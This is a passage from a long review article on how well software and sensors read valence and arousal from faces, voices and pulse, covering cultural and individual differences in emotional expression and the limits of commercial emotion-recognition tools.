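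FaceReader's average score for pleasant pictures peaked in the fourth second, only 0.03 above its starting level on a scale from −1 to +1. EMG separated the three kinds of picture within the first second, but FaceReader did not separate any of them until the third. With this delay, a researcher could easily attribute a reaction to the wrong scene in a film whose mood changes every few seconds.

For arousal, the software did worse:

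| Correlation across the 60 pictures | With arousal ratings | With valence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FaceReader arousal | .27 | −.48 |
| Skin conductance | .40 | −.13 |

FaceReader's arousal score correlated more strongly with how unpleasant the pictures were than with how arousing they were. Höfling and colleagues give its correlation with pleasantness as −.48 in one place and −.42 in another, and its correlation with arousal as .27. The score was highest for unpleasant pictures and also rose for neutral ones. It measures how much the face moves, and they think unpleasant expressions involve more muscles than pleasant ones.

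Even the .27 may overstate how well the software reads arousal. The volunteers rated the unpleasant pictures as more arousing than the pleasant ones (5.79 against 4.56 on average), so a score that responded only to displeasure would correlate somewhat with their arousal ratings.

### The same software on an unobstructed face

Höfling and colleagues did not think the electrodes interfered with the software, because the electrodes did not cover the parts of the face it relies on. A later experiment by Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) casts doubt on this. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared 43 people who wore electrodes on their faces with 45 who did not.

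The researchers gave each participant the equivalent of about 12 US dollars and showed them 32 photographs of dogs, chosen to evoke pleasant, neutral and unpleasant feelings. Participants looked at each dog for six seconds while FaceReader 8 analysed their faces, then decided how much real money to donate, up to a fixed limit per picture. Afterwards they saw all the photographs again and rated their feelings from 1 to 9.

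| Correlation across the 32 pictures | With electrodes | Without electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| FaceReader valence and self-reported valence | .46 | .87 |
| FaceReader arousal and self-reported arousal | Not significant | Not significant |
| FaceReader valence and donations | −.51 | −.83 |

The two groups gave nearly the same ratings and donations, so a difference in feelings cannot explain the gap between .46 and .87. The electrodes are the likely cause, but four people with electrodes also wore glasses and two had short beards, whereas nobody in the other group had either. The software also analysed the electrode group's videos at half the rate. The size of the effect matters more to users than its exact cause, because drivers and shoppers also wear glasses and have beards.

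Shepelenko and colleagues corrected for each person's resting expression by subtracting their score in the second before a picture appeared from their score while it was on screen. If someone's resting face scores −0.15 and rises to −0.05 at the sight of a puppy, the corrected score is +0.10, a pleasant reaction. Without this correction, the correlation for the unobstructed group fell from .87 to .71. A shop camera usually has no resting score to subtract.

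The unobstructed group also rated six emotions. The correlation between software and self-report was .87 for both valence and happiness, the best category, compared with .60 for anger and .55 for sadness. This is roughly what one would expect if the software can tell that a face looks unhappy but is less good at telling which unpleasant emotion it shows.

The correlation of .87 comes from averages for each picture, so it doesn't show that the software can read a person's mood. The electrode data show how little such figures depend on individuals. Activity in the frowning muscle correlated at −.87 with the ratings of the people who wore the electrodes, and at −.91 with the ratings of the other group, whose muscle activity was not recorded. Both groups found the same dogs sad, so the muscle activity of one group predicted the average feelings of the other very well. A charity could use such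 a measurement to choose a photograph for an appeal, since the dogs that made people feel worse also received more money.

### Other tests of commercial software

Software does best with deliberate expressions. FaceReader 6 identified 88% of the expressions in two standard sets of posed faces, according to Shepelenko and colleagues' review of earlier tests. *What's in a face*, by Höfling, Alpers and colleagues, compared photographs of 70 trained actors with videos of 70 untrained students who imitated six expressions. FaceReader's scores for the intended emotion were lower for the students. The gap was moderate for anger, very large for joy and sadness, and larger still for surprise, fear and disgust.

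Spontaneous reactions are even weaker. In *Automatic facial coding versus electromyography of mimicked, passive, and inhibited facial response*, Höfling, Alpers and colleagues (2021) had people imitate happy, neutral and angry faces, look at them passively, or suppress their reactions. FaceReader software and EMG electrodes both distinguished the three expressions when people imitated them. When people only looked or suppressed their reactions, the electrodes still picked up changes that the software missed.

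Affdex, a rival program, shares this weakness. It judged valence correctly for 73% of standard posed pictures but only 55% of moving videos, according to figures cited in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (Nyman, Noromies and colleagues, 2025). Newer tools have improved. Shepelenko and colleagues report that FaceReader 9 and two free programs, Py-Feat and OpenFace, detected raised lip corners that matched activity in the smiling muscle when people were just looking at pictures, though all three were slower and less sensitive than electrodes.

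Longer and more entertaining material may produce stronger reactions. Höfling and Alpers (2023), in *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, filmed people watching award-winning television commercials and asked them after each one how much joy, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise they had felt. The facial movements recorded by the software predicted these ratings. Adding them to the emotion ratings also improved predictions of how much people liked the advertisement and the brand. But the researchers had to discard 38 of their 257 participants, about 15%, because the software could not track their faces properly, for instance when a hand or scarf covered part of the face. They had already excluded anyone who wore glasses.

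### Winning, losing and smiling politely

Mild feelings barely show on the face, and some strong feelings are also hard to read from it. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers who saw only the body could tell the winners from the losers, but viewers who saw only the face could not.

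The researchers then combined winning faces with losing bodies and losing faces with winning bodies. Viewers mostly judged the combined images by the body. They also believed they saw triumph or defeat in the face, although the face alone had not helped them. Alexander Todorov concluded in Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) that the face "tells us much less than we think".

The finding has held up fairly well. Camerer and colleagues reproduced it in their project to replicate social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin (2026), in *I react to bodies but not faces*, found the same effect on judgements of valence, but their five experiments only partly confirmed the results when they extended the method to other tasks.

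The researchers inferred the players' feelings from the score, but a winner's feelings may be as mixed as a judo fighter's. The viewers' failure also does not prove that the faces contained no information, since a computer might find a difference that people overlook. However, a system trained on observers' ratings of such faces would have learned labels that were no better than guesses, or that reflected the players' bodies rather than their faces.

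Polite smiles are also hard to tell from smiles of pleasure, as an experiment by Nyman and colleagues shows. They interviewed 75 students about their well-being over a computer link. Some spoke to a live interviewer, and others, without knowing it, to prerecorded clips of the same person. Emotion-recognition software recorded more joy in the live interviews. The joy scores alone cannot show whether the students enjoyed these interviews more or smiled more because a live interviewer gave them more to respond to.

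People can also feel pleasure without smiling much. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall events in which they had felt 22 positive emotions and talk about each one alone in front of a camera. They then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed the emotion most strongly, and FaceReader 9 identified the facial movements. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight of the emotions, including elation and positive surprise. Nine had other distinctive movements, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin for determination. Five, including admiration, had none.

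The analysis identified movements that were more typical of one positive emotion than of the others, so it would not count a smile that accompanied all of them. People who felt admiration or interest may therefore still have smiled. But the results show that the size of a smile is a poor measure of how pleasant an experience is. FaceReader's valence rule would probably score determination with a raised chin as neutral or negative.

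### Why a still face shows little arousal

Someone sitting with a relaxed face may be drowsy, calm, concentrating or terrified of being noticed. These states differ mostly in heart activity, sweating and the body's readiness to act, and few of those differences show consistently on the face.

A strong expression suggests a strong feeling, but strength is not the same as arousal. Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, secretly filmed people looking at 25 emotional slides. Judges who later watched the films rated expressions as most intense when people had found a slide either very pleasant or very unpleasant, so the ratings followed how far a feeling was from neutral. An arousal score based on intensity would therefore be wrong for the same people as one inferred from the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal.

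Individual movements are not much help either. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) related 18 action units on viewers' faces to the valence and arousal that the viewers reported after each video. As one would expect, raised lip corners went with pleasant feelings, and raised inner brows and a wrinkled nose with unpleasant ones. Of the five movements most closely related to arousal, parted lips, lowered lip corners and sucked-in lips went with higher arousal, while a dropped jaw and lowered brows went with lower arousal.

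There is no obvious reason why parting the lips should signal excitement and dropping the jaw the opposite. The pattern may reflect these particular videos, or it may arise because viewers gave one rating for a whole video while their faces kept changing. It also conflicts with FaceReader's rule that a dropped jaw raises the arousal score.

### Movement, voice and eyelids

A photograph also misses the quick movements of someone agitated, who may shift about, turn their head sharply or change expression several times in a few seconds. A video would record these. But FaceReader's arousal score measured facial movement, and people's own ratings hardly followed it in either of the experiments above. Höfling and colleagues suggest that software should also measure how people turn their heads away from unpleasant things. That would probably improve estimates of valence more than estimates of arousal.

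The voice is a more promising source, since excited people tend to speak louder and faster. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether a system that learns from observers' ratings of speech can predict what speakers say they felt. They trained WavLM, a speech network, on clips from podcasts, and tested it on recordings of people speaking for about two minutes at a time. The speakers had rated their own valence and arousal after each monologue, and observers had rated the same recordings. The scores are CCCs:

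| Comparison | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| System's estimates and observers' ratings | .42 | .48 |
| System's estimates and speakers' own ratings | .26 | .03 |
| Observers' ratings and speakers' own ratings | .30 | −.04 |

The system could predict how aroused the speakers sounded to observers, but not how aroused they said they felt. The observers were no better at judging felt arousal. Some people sound lively whatever their mood, and others speak evenly when highly aroused. A single rating is also a crude measure of how someone felt during a two-minute monologue. Actors in another collection who rated their own performances agreed much better with observers (.78 for valence and .56 for arousal), but like those in Busso and Narayanan's study, they had watched the recordings first.

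Words can provide information about valence even without a reading of the face. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-20B, to grade how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker, and then to estimate valence from the transcript. The CCC with the speakers' own ratings was about .8 for the most significant monologues and close to zero for the least significant. But because the same model graded the significance and estimated the valence, it may have given high grades to monologues in which the speakers made their feelings plain. In *PAIR* (2026), an AI system that converses with people about their feelings, estimates of valence matched users' own ratings better (*r* = .68) than estimates of arousal did.

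Arousal is easiest to read from a face at the sleepy end of the scale. Tired people blink more slowly, and their eyelids droop. Driver-monitoring systems often use a measure called PERCLOS, the share of a period for which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. For example, if the eyelids cover that much of the pupil in 270 of the 1,800 frames in a minute of video, PERCLOS is 15%.

Eyelid closure is a fairly direct physical effect of sleepiness, so using it to detect drowsiness in drivers does not require a theory of emotional expression. But it hardly distinguishes calm from panic once a driver is wide awake. Closed eyes also do not always mean low arousal. Manokara and colleagues found that raised cheeks and closed eyes were typical of sexual desire, and Serena Williams squeezed her eyes shut in triumph.

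### Measuring the pulse from skin colour

A camera can also measure the body without reading the expression. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light. The change is too small to see, but a program can extract it from a video. The technique is called remote photoplethysmography. Zeng and colleagues include it in their free toolkit, and one of their two methods works in three stages:

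1. Align the face in each frame and select areas of skin.
2. Average the colour of the skin in each frame, and recover the pulse wave from the way the averages change over a sliding window of time.
3. Convert the rhythm of the wave into beats per minute.

If the wave repeats 1.2 times a second, the heart rate is 72 beats per minute. A ten-second window contains about 12 beats at that rate, so miscounting by one changes the result by six beats per minute. Movement and changing light can cause such errors.

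Zeng and colleagues' toolkit estimates expressions, action units, valence and arousal in one part and heart rate in another. The separation is sensible because the two measurements can fail for different reasons. Hiding one's feelings behind a straight face can make the first inaccurate, but the second uses the face mainly as an area of bare skin from which to measure the pulse.

Inferring felt arousal from heart rate is a further, doubtful step. The heart also speeds up when people climb stairs or drink coffee. In Lang and colleagues' factor analysis, heart rate grouped with valence and facial muscle activity, not with arousal. When people look at pictures, their hearts tend to slow most for the unpleasant ones, which are often among the most arousing. A system that treated a slower pulse as a sign of calm would therefore tend to misjudge people's responses to these pictures.

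Skin conductance is arguably a better measure of arousal, but it requires electrodes on the skin, which an ordinary camera cannot replace. In Höfling and colleagues' experiment, it correlated with arousal ratings at only .40, even after averaging over 43 people. Arousal is therefore hard to read partly because the activation people report does not closely follow any one bodily signal, in the face or elsewhere.

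### How the two dimensions compare

| Evidence | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Facial EMG and self-report, averaged over people (Höfling and colleagues) | .78 | −.27 |
| FaceReader and self-report, averaged over people (Höfling and colleagues; Shepelenko and colleagues) | .46 to .87 | .27 in one experiment, not significant in the other |
| Facial EMG and self-report, less heavily averaged (*Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition*) | −.26 (frown), .28 (smile) | −.07 (frown), .07 (smile) |
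| Main cause of misleading readings | Polite smiles, weak reactions, extreme moments | Still faces, and movement that reflects displeasure or speech |

The evidence that faces show valence is good for groups. Several laboratories, using both electrodes and software, have found that people's faces respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and activity in the frowning muscle tracks valence across its whole range. The evidence for software is more limited, since software detects pleasure better than displeasure and its best result comes from 45 people with unobstructed faces looking at dogs. The evidence does not show that one person's valence at a given moment is much easier to read than their emotion category.

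The evidence for arousal is weak even for groups. Drowsiness is the main exception, and there the eyelids do the work.

When people rate their own feelings, observers, electrodes and software match those ratings more closely on valence than on arousal. The scores of machine-learning systems suggest nearly the opposite. The winning system in the 2026 contest did better on arousal than on valence on the validation videos. But observers supplied the labels for those videos, so a buyer can't infer from the scores that the system's arousal number is the better guide to what people feel.

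## Differences between cultures

Much of the evidence on facial expressions of emotion comes from Europeans and North Americans, as do many of the ratings used to train automated systems. AffectNet's twelve annotators, for example, worked in Denver. A system trained on their ratings may be used to estimate the mood of a driver in Seoul or a shopper in Nairobi.

Whether software can read valence and arousal from faces across cultures depends on three things that are easily confused: whether languages sort feelings by pleasantness and activation, whether people see the same valence and arousal in a given face, and whether people move their faces in the same way when they feel the same. Even if every language sorted feelings this way, people in different cultures could still smile on different occasions.

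### Words for feelings

Russell's 1980 studies used English words. *Studying affect among the Chinese* (Yik, 2009) describes later studies in Chinese. Chinese-speaking residents of Canada sorted emotion words by similarity, and multidimensional scaling put the words in a rough circle whose axes looked like pleasure and arousal. Russell, Lewicka and Niit (1989) got a similar result in Hong Kong using photographs of facial expressions instead of words. In 1992 other researchers found the same two axes in people's ratings of emotional episodes they remembered, which are a little closer to felt affect. Yik's *Affect among Koreans* lists replications of the circle in Chinese, Croatian, Estonian, Greek, Gujarati, Japanese, Polish and Spanish.

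Studies of this kind have a weakness if the researcher translates a list of English emotion words. The list leaves out any feeling that has a name in Gujarati but not in English, so the study cannot test whether that feeling fits the circle.

Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared emotion concepts across languages without asking anyone to judge how similar the concepts were. They searched 2,474 spoken languages for colexifications, cases in which one word has several related meanings (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, *The Meaning of Emotion*, 2019). English "funny", for instance, means both amusing and odd. If many languages use a single word for two feelings, their speakers presumably find the two alike. The researchers built a network for each language family by linking emotion concepts that shared a word, then compared the networks.

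The networks differed a good deal, so the feelings closest to "anger" in one language family were not always closest to it in another. Families that were near each other geographically had more similar networks, which suggests that people pick up ways of dividing feelings from their neighbours. But in every family, valence and activation were the main dimensions that distinguished emotion concepts. This is about the best evidence that the two dimensions are not peculiar to English. It still concerns vocabulary, and doesn't show that the two dimensions are enough to describe emotion. Fontaine and colleagues, who also studied the meanings of words, found that control mattered more than arousal in their three languages.

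### Minimal universality and the trouble with multiple choice

In the mid-1990s Russell suggested that a viewer from any culture can tell from a face roughly whether a person feels good or bad, and how activated they are, but may not see "anger" in a scowl. He called this hypothesis minimal universality. If he is right, software that estimates valence and arousal should work better across cultures than software that names emotions.

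The hypothesis also explains how experiments could make emotion categories look universal when they are not. For example, a viewer might be able to tell only whether a face is pleasant or unpleasant. A researcher shows this viewer five faces, one each for happiness, anger, fear, sadness and disgust, and asks the viewer to choose the right word for each face from those five. The viewer always gets the smile right, since only one of the words is pleasant, and guesses among the other four words for each remaining face. The expected score is (100% + 4 × 25%) / 5 = 40%, twice the 20% expected from random guessing.

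Suppose the viewer can also read arousal, and treats sadness as the only one of the four unpleasant emotions that is not activated. The viewer then also identifies sadness every time and each of the other three a third of the time, which raises the score to 60%. A researcher who compared that score with the 20% expected by chance might well report that the viewer recognises basic emotions.

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) found only six published experiments that had compared Westerners with people who had little contact with Western culture. Strong evidence of universality came only from experiments in which the researchers supplied emotion words or short stories, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and not from those that let people answer freely.

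### The Himba

Gendron and colleagues compared how the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston sorted faces by emotion. They analysed the answers of 54 Himba from two remote villages and 67 museum visitors. Each participant received 36 photographs, in which six African American models each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face, and sorted them into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. Half of each group sorted without help. The others heard the six emotion words in their own language and were reminded of them as they sorted.

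A cluster analysis, which finds the photographs that people tended to put together, gave the following results:

| | Faces that formed their own group, no words | Faces that formed their own group, with words |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Smiling, scowling, wide-eyed, neutral | All six |
| Himba | Smiling, wide-eyed, mostly neutral | Smiling, wide-eyed |

Even the Americans mixed up pouting and nose-wrinkling faces until they heard the words "sadness" and "disgust". The words helped the Himba less, and after hearing them the Himba put more of the unpleasant faces in the neutral group.

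The two groups also described their piles differently. Americans used about 4.5 emotion words each, such as "sadness", and the Himba used fewer than one. The Himba more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something. This doesn't quite fit minimal universality either, because "looking" doesn't indicate valence.

The smiling and wide-eyed groups are not enough to show that happiness and fear are universal. The smiles were the only pleasant faces in the set and the frightened faces were the most activated, so a viewer who could see only valence and arousal would have made the same two piles as one who recognised happiness and fear. Telling these two explanations apart would take several kinds of face from each quarter of the circle, for example both calm and excited pleasant ones, and Gendron and colleagues say that their experiment did not test this.

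Gendron and colleagues (2014) played Western vocal expressions of emotion to Himba listeners, who had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The listeners beat chance when the wrong answer differed from the right one in valence, but not when it differed only in arousal. This supports the valence part of Russell's hypothesis but not the arousal part, even though one would expect arousal to be easiest to recognize in voices.

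### Trobriand Islanders, the Mwani and the Hadza

*Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016) compared 68 children and adolescents from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea with 113 Spanish children, and also tested a smaller group of Mwani children on an island off Mozambique. The Trobriand and Mwani children agreed far less than the Spanish children on which face went with which emotion. De Montfort University's *Facial expression expert who spent over a year living with tropical islanders* quotes Crivelli's view that Trobriand, Mwani and Himba participants do not recognise basic emotions in faces but do attribute "feeling good or bad as Westerners do".

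In one study, Trobriand adolescents matched the gasping, wide-eyed face that Westerners call fear with anger and threat. Fear and anger are different categories, but they are close together on the circumplex because both are unpleasant and activated. A valence-arousal system could therefore be roughly right about such a face where a classifier that labelled it fear would be wrong. But the system would not show whether the person was frightened or threatening, which matters most to someone facing them.

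A later pair of studies, *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Studies of people with little outside contact are important because the participants cannot have learned Western expressions from films. But there are few such studies, most are small, and opponents of basic emotion theory did most of them. Russell co-wrote the Trobriand and Mwani study, and Barrett co-wrote the Himba one. In most of the studies, participants judged Western poses, so the results don't show what emotions they would see in their neighbours' faces.

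### Expressions built from random movements

Jack and colleagues (2012) avoided ready-made poses altogether. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* explains their method:

1. A program picks a few of 42 action units at random, such as a raised outer brow, a pulled lip corner and parted lips, and gives each a random timing and strength.
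2. An animated face makes these movements for 1.25 seconds.
3. The observer chooses one of six emotions, or none if the face fits none of them.
4. After thousands of animations, the researchers work out which movements made the observer answer "anger", which "fear", and so on.

*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes a study that modelled the face each of 15 Europeans and 15 Chinese people had in mind for each of six emotions. The Europeans imagined a distinct face for each emotion, but the Chinese participants' imagined faces for surprise, fear, disgust and anger overlapped. The Chinese participants also relied more on the eyes, while the Europeans relied more on the mouth.

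Two groups of 15 are small, but each observer gave thousands of answers, and the result fits a pattern in conventional tests. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that East Asian participants are often significantly worse than Westerners at recognising the same four emotions in standard photographs. It also describes a later project in which Jack and colleagues modelled the faces for more than 60 emotions in both cultures. These reduced to four basic shared patterns, each conveying a distinct combination of valence, arousal and dominance. This supports a version of minimal universality that includes dominance as a third dimension.

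### How people show what they feel

The findings above are about how viewers interpret faces. Researchers have done much less work on whether people in different countries make the same faces. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, found only 21 suitable studies published since 1972. According to their table, all four studies of posed expressions found cultural differences, compared with 8 of the 14 that dealt only with spontaneous ones. The differences in spontaneous expressions were mostly in how strongly or how often people made a movement.

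In the best-known experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films and reacted in similar ways. But when a high-status experimenter sat in the room, the Japanese students hid their distress behind smiles, while the Americans did not change their expressions. At the 2004 Olympics, athletes from all regions looked much alike at the moment of winning or losing, but those from collectivist countries, where people put more weight on group harmony, began to mask their reactions within seconds. A camera would therefore have recorded a cultural difference only if it caught the later seconds.

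Cultural differences in posed expressions matter for software with fixed rules. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues, 2019) used FaceReader to analyse the faces of 65 Japanese people as they showed six emotions, first by imitating photographs and then in response to imagined scenarios. The participants could copy the standard faces, but their expressions matched those faces less well when they responded to the scenarios. For disgust, they tended not to wrinkle their noses.

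Reports of felt emotion are the better test. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* collected them along with 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The facial movements predicted at least 12 kinds of reported experience. People in all three regions made similar movements when they reported similar experiences, but many movements differed in intensity in Japan. Such differences directly cause errors in arousal estimates, which often depend on how strong an expression is.

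### Six million videos

Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, describe a far larger study of when people make particular faces. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* adds details. The study had several stages:

1. Raters marked the expressions they saw in 186,744 short YouTube clips, choosing from 28 labels such as awe and amusement.
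2. A neural network learned to predict these ratings from the moving face. The researchers kept the 16 expressions it handled best.
3. The network labelled 3 million phone videos from 144 countries. Another network sorted the same videos into 653 contexts, such as weddings and practical jokes.
4. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers correlated every expression with every context, which makes more than 10,000 correlations per region.
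5. They compared the regions' sets of correlations with one another.

The regions shared 70% of the associations between facial expressions and contexts. Faces labelled "triumph" went with sport, "awe" with fireworks and "pain" with weight lifting. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones, and Africa was more similar to the Middle East than to India. Because the network that identified the contexts also processed the faces, the faces might have influenced its results. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, taking contexts only from titles and descriptions. The results were similar but slightly weaker.

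The 70% describes how similar the regions are, not how much a face reveals. If a triumphant face were only slightly more common at sporting events than elsewhere, but equally so in every region, the association would count as fully shared, yet it would hardly help anyone guess what the person was watching, let alone feeling. Cowen told Scientific American that the same face at a match might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

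The main objection is to the labels, because all the raters were English speakers in India and had to choose emotion words instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Barrett warned that the raters' beliefs could pass into the network. This casts more doubt on the names of the expressions than on the regularities. If the network responds to the same movement everywhere, then that movement does accompany sport everywhere, whether or not "triumph" is the right word for it. But the method is biased towards finding similarity, because an expression found only in Peru or Mongolia and missing from the list could not lower the 70%. The people in the videos, or somebody else, had also chosen to film and share them, so some of those people were surely performing.

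### One network, six sets of meanings

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim, Cowen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid relying on raters from one country. They showed 4,659 photographs of faces to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each person imitated some of the photographs in front of a webcam and rated what each expression meant on 48 scales for emotions and mental states, in Amharic, Chinese, English or Spanish. Other people in each country then rated the imitations made there.

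The imitations avoid a problem with ordinary photographs. If most of the scowling faces in a collection belong to men, a network can learn to associate men with anger. Here about 90 randomly assigned people had copied each expression, so the age, sex and skin colour of the person on screen did not predict the rating. The network also had a separate output for each scale in each country, 288 in all, and its training did not specify that "anger" and "enojo" should match.

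Brooks and colleagues found 28 patterns of facial movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them had much the same meaning in all six countries studied. The expression that people in three countries called awkward meant determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. Overall, the meanings were 63% preserved across countries. The researchers attribute the other 37% to cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, so the true agreement is probably higher than 63%.

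The study found considerably more agreement than the small-scale societies showed. Some of the gap must come from the participants, who had webcams and internet access and have presumably seen many of the same films. Some may come from the task, since everyone chose from the same 48 concepts, and a Himba herder who saw a face as "looking" could not have given that answer. The study measured perceived meaning, not felt affect, and did not collect ratings of valence and arousal.

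### The feelings people want

Cultures also differ in which feelings they value. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the affect people feel from their ideal affect, the states they would like to be in. In 2006 Tsai, Knutson and Fung compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. The European Americans valued excitement and other activated pleasant states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did, and valued calm less.

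Culture may affect what people expect a pleased face to look like. *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures* used the random-movement method with 40 Western and 40 East Asian observers, each of whom judged 3,600 animations for pain or orgasm. The two groups expected similar faces for pain. For orgasm, Westerners tended to expect wide eyes and a gaping mouth, while East Asians tended to expect a smile. A broad smile that suggests competence in Western countries may suggest naivety in East Asian ones. A rater who thinks of happiness as excitement could therefore give a quiet, closed-mouth smile a lower valence rating than the person smiling would.

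### How culture gets into a trained system

A trained system's readings depend on both the culture of the people in its training pictures and the culture of the people who rated them, and the two can cause different errors.

One study that Gallant and colleagues reviewed covered 740,984 adults in 12 countries who watched commercials. Viewers in individualist countries lowered their brows more. Suppose viewers in two countries dislike a commercial equally, with a felt valence of −0.5, but lower their brows to a strength of 0.5 in one country and 0.3 in the other. A system trained in the first country to treat brow strength as a direct measure of displeasure would output −0.5 and −0.3, and the advertiser would conclude that viewers in the second country liked the commercial better. Subtracting each viewer's resting expression would not help, because the viewers differ in how far their brows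 move, not where they start. Comparing two commercials within one country would be safer.

A system learns how its raters read faces and applies that reading to everyone. SEWA's organisers hired annotators from each speaker's culture, which keeps the labels close to what the speaker's compatriots would see. But a score of +0.4 may then mean different things from Hungarian and Chinese annotators, and a system trained on both has to average over the difference. Brooks and colleagues' design suggests instead giving the system separate valence and arousal outputs for each group of raters. Users would then have to choose whose impression they want. A film distributor would choose raters from the audience's country, and a carmaker would probably choose raters from the driver's.

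A single concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for a whole test set can look good even if the system does badly on everyone outside the majority culture. A developer could train on recordings from five of SEWA's six cultures and test on the sixth, but a lower score there might not mean that the system misreads faces, because the CCC also falls if the new raters use less of the scale. Reporting the Pearson correlation alongside the CCC for each culture would distinguish a system that misreads faces from one whose scale needs adjusting.

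## Differences between individuals

Comparisons between countries average over people who differ considerably. Software that estimates one driver's mood has to account for differences in how people feel, how much of a feeling shows on the face, and how well raters and machines judge different faces.

### Round circles and flat ones

For about ten years, Barrett's laboratory gave people palmtop computers that prompted them at intervals over several weeks to rate their current feelings with emotion words. The researchers then drew a circle for each person from that person's ratings. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau reproduce two of these circles. One is nearly round, which means that the person used the words for many distinct feelings. The other is an ellipse stretched along the valence axis, and someone with this pattern may use "angry", "sad" and "afraid" to mean little more than "bad".

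The laboratory measures the shape with two numbers. Valence focus is the share of the variance in a person's reports explained by the pleasantness of the words, and arousal focus is the share explained by the words' activation. Neither number describes a person's usual mood, so a cheerful person and a gloomy one can both have a high valence focus.

A simplified calculation shows how the flattening comes about. "Distress" and "depression" are a right angle apart on Russell's circle, at 135° and 225°. If *V* is the variance of a person's valence over time, *A* is the variance of their arousal, and the two are uncorrelated, then:

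correlation between distress and depression = (*V* − *A*) / (*V* + *A*)

When *V* and *A* are equal, the correlation between distress and depression is 0 and the structure is circular. When *A* is a tenth of *V*, the correlation is .82, so the person nearly always reports distress and depression together. When *A* is ten times *V*, the correlation is −.82, so the person reports distress with excitement instead and uses "excited" and "nervous" almost interchangeably. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau also observed this last pattern, though less often.

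Other tests suggest that these people differ in more than vocabulary. In one, participants moved slowly through films of faces changing from neutral to happy, sad or angry, and stopped when they first saw emotion in the face. Those with a high valence focus stopped earlier. In two other studies, people with a high arousal focus were better at judging whether a series of tones was in time with their own heartbeat.

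Software that estimates arousal can seem less accurate than it is when tested on people whose circumplex is flattened, because their reported arousal varies little. Suppose that a system's arousal estimates contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 for every user. If one user's reported arousal has a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimates can correlate with her reports at .80. If another user's has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the best possible correlation is .32. A developer who tested the system on the second user would conclude that it couldn't estimate arousal, when the correlation is low mainly because her reports vary so little.

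### Different links between valence and arousal

The V-shaped relation between valence and arousal is also an average across individuals. Kuppens and colleagues fitted a separate line for each person in the five data sets where people had reported their feelings repeatedly, and in every set the lines varied widely around the average. Among people who each rated 60 photographs, almost every possible relation appeared.

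For most participants, feeling good meant feeling excited, and feeling bad meant feeling tense or irritated. For others, feeling good meant feeling relaxed, and feeling bad meant feeling low. Others showed no link between valence and arousal. Each participant's line was based on only nine paintings, so the lines would differ by chance alone, but the Americans who gave about 201 reports each also differed widely.

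Some of the variation is related to personality. In a preliminary study by the same group, extraverts tended to feel good when their arousal was high. People high in neuroticism tended to feel bad when their arousal was low, and to become highly aroused when they felt bad.

A system that infers arousal from the average V will therefore do worst for people whose happiest moments are quiet ones.

### How much people show

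Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Moderation Effect of Emotional Expressivity on the Associations Between Schizotypal Traits*, filmed 86 Chinese students while they watched film clips and while they talked about the best and worst events of their lives, then analysed the recordings with FaceReader. When the students described happy events, the women's valence scores were about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the men's. If the scores follow bell curves, the average woman scored higher than about 82% of the men. In a questionnaire, the women also described themselves as more expressive. It is unclear from the scores whether the men felt less pleased, remembered milder events or showed their feelings less. A shop that used such software to compare its male and female customers would have the same problem.

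Zhang and colleagues review earlier studies in which autistic people showed less intense positive expressions than others while watching pleasant clips. But when they recalled events from their lives, their happy, angry and sad expressions were more intense. A correction that made automated readings more accurate in one situation could therefore make them less accurate in the other.

The students in Zhang and colleagues' study had no diagnosis, but they filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits. Those who reported more difficulty with social skills had slightly lower FaceReader arousal scores during unpleasant clips (*r* = −.24) and unpleasant memories (*r* = −.23). These correlations are weak evidence because the study's trait scores, software outputs and recording conditions allow more than 200 pairings. About 11 of these would reach significance by chance, and the paper reports 21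 significant correlations.

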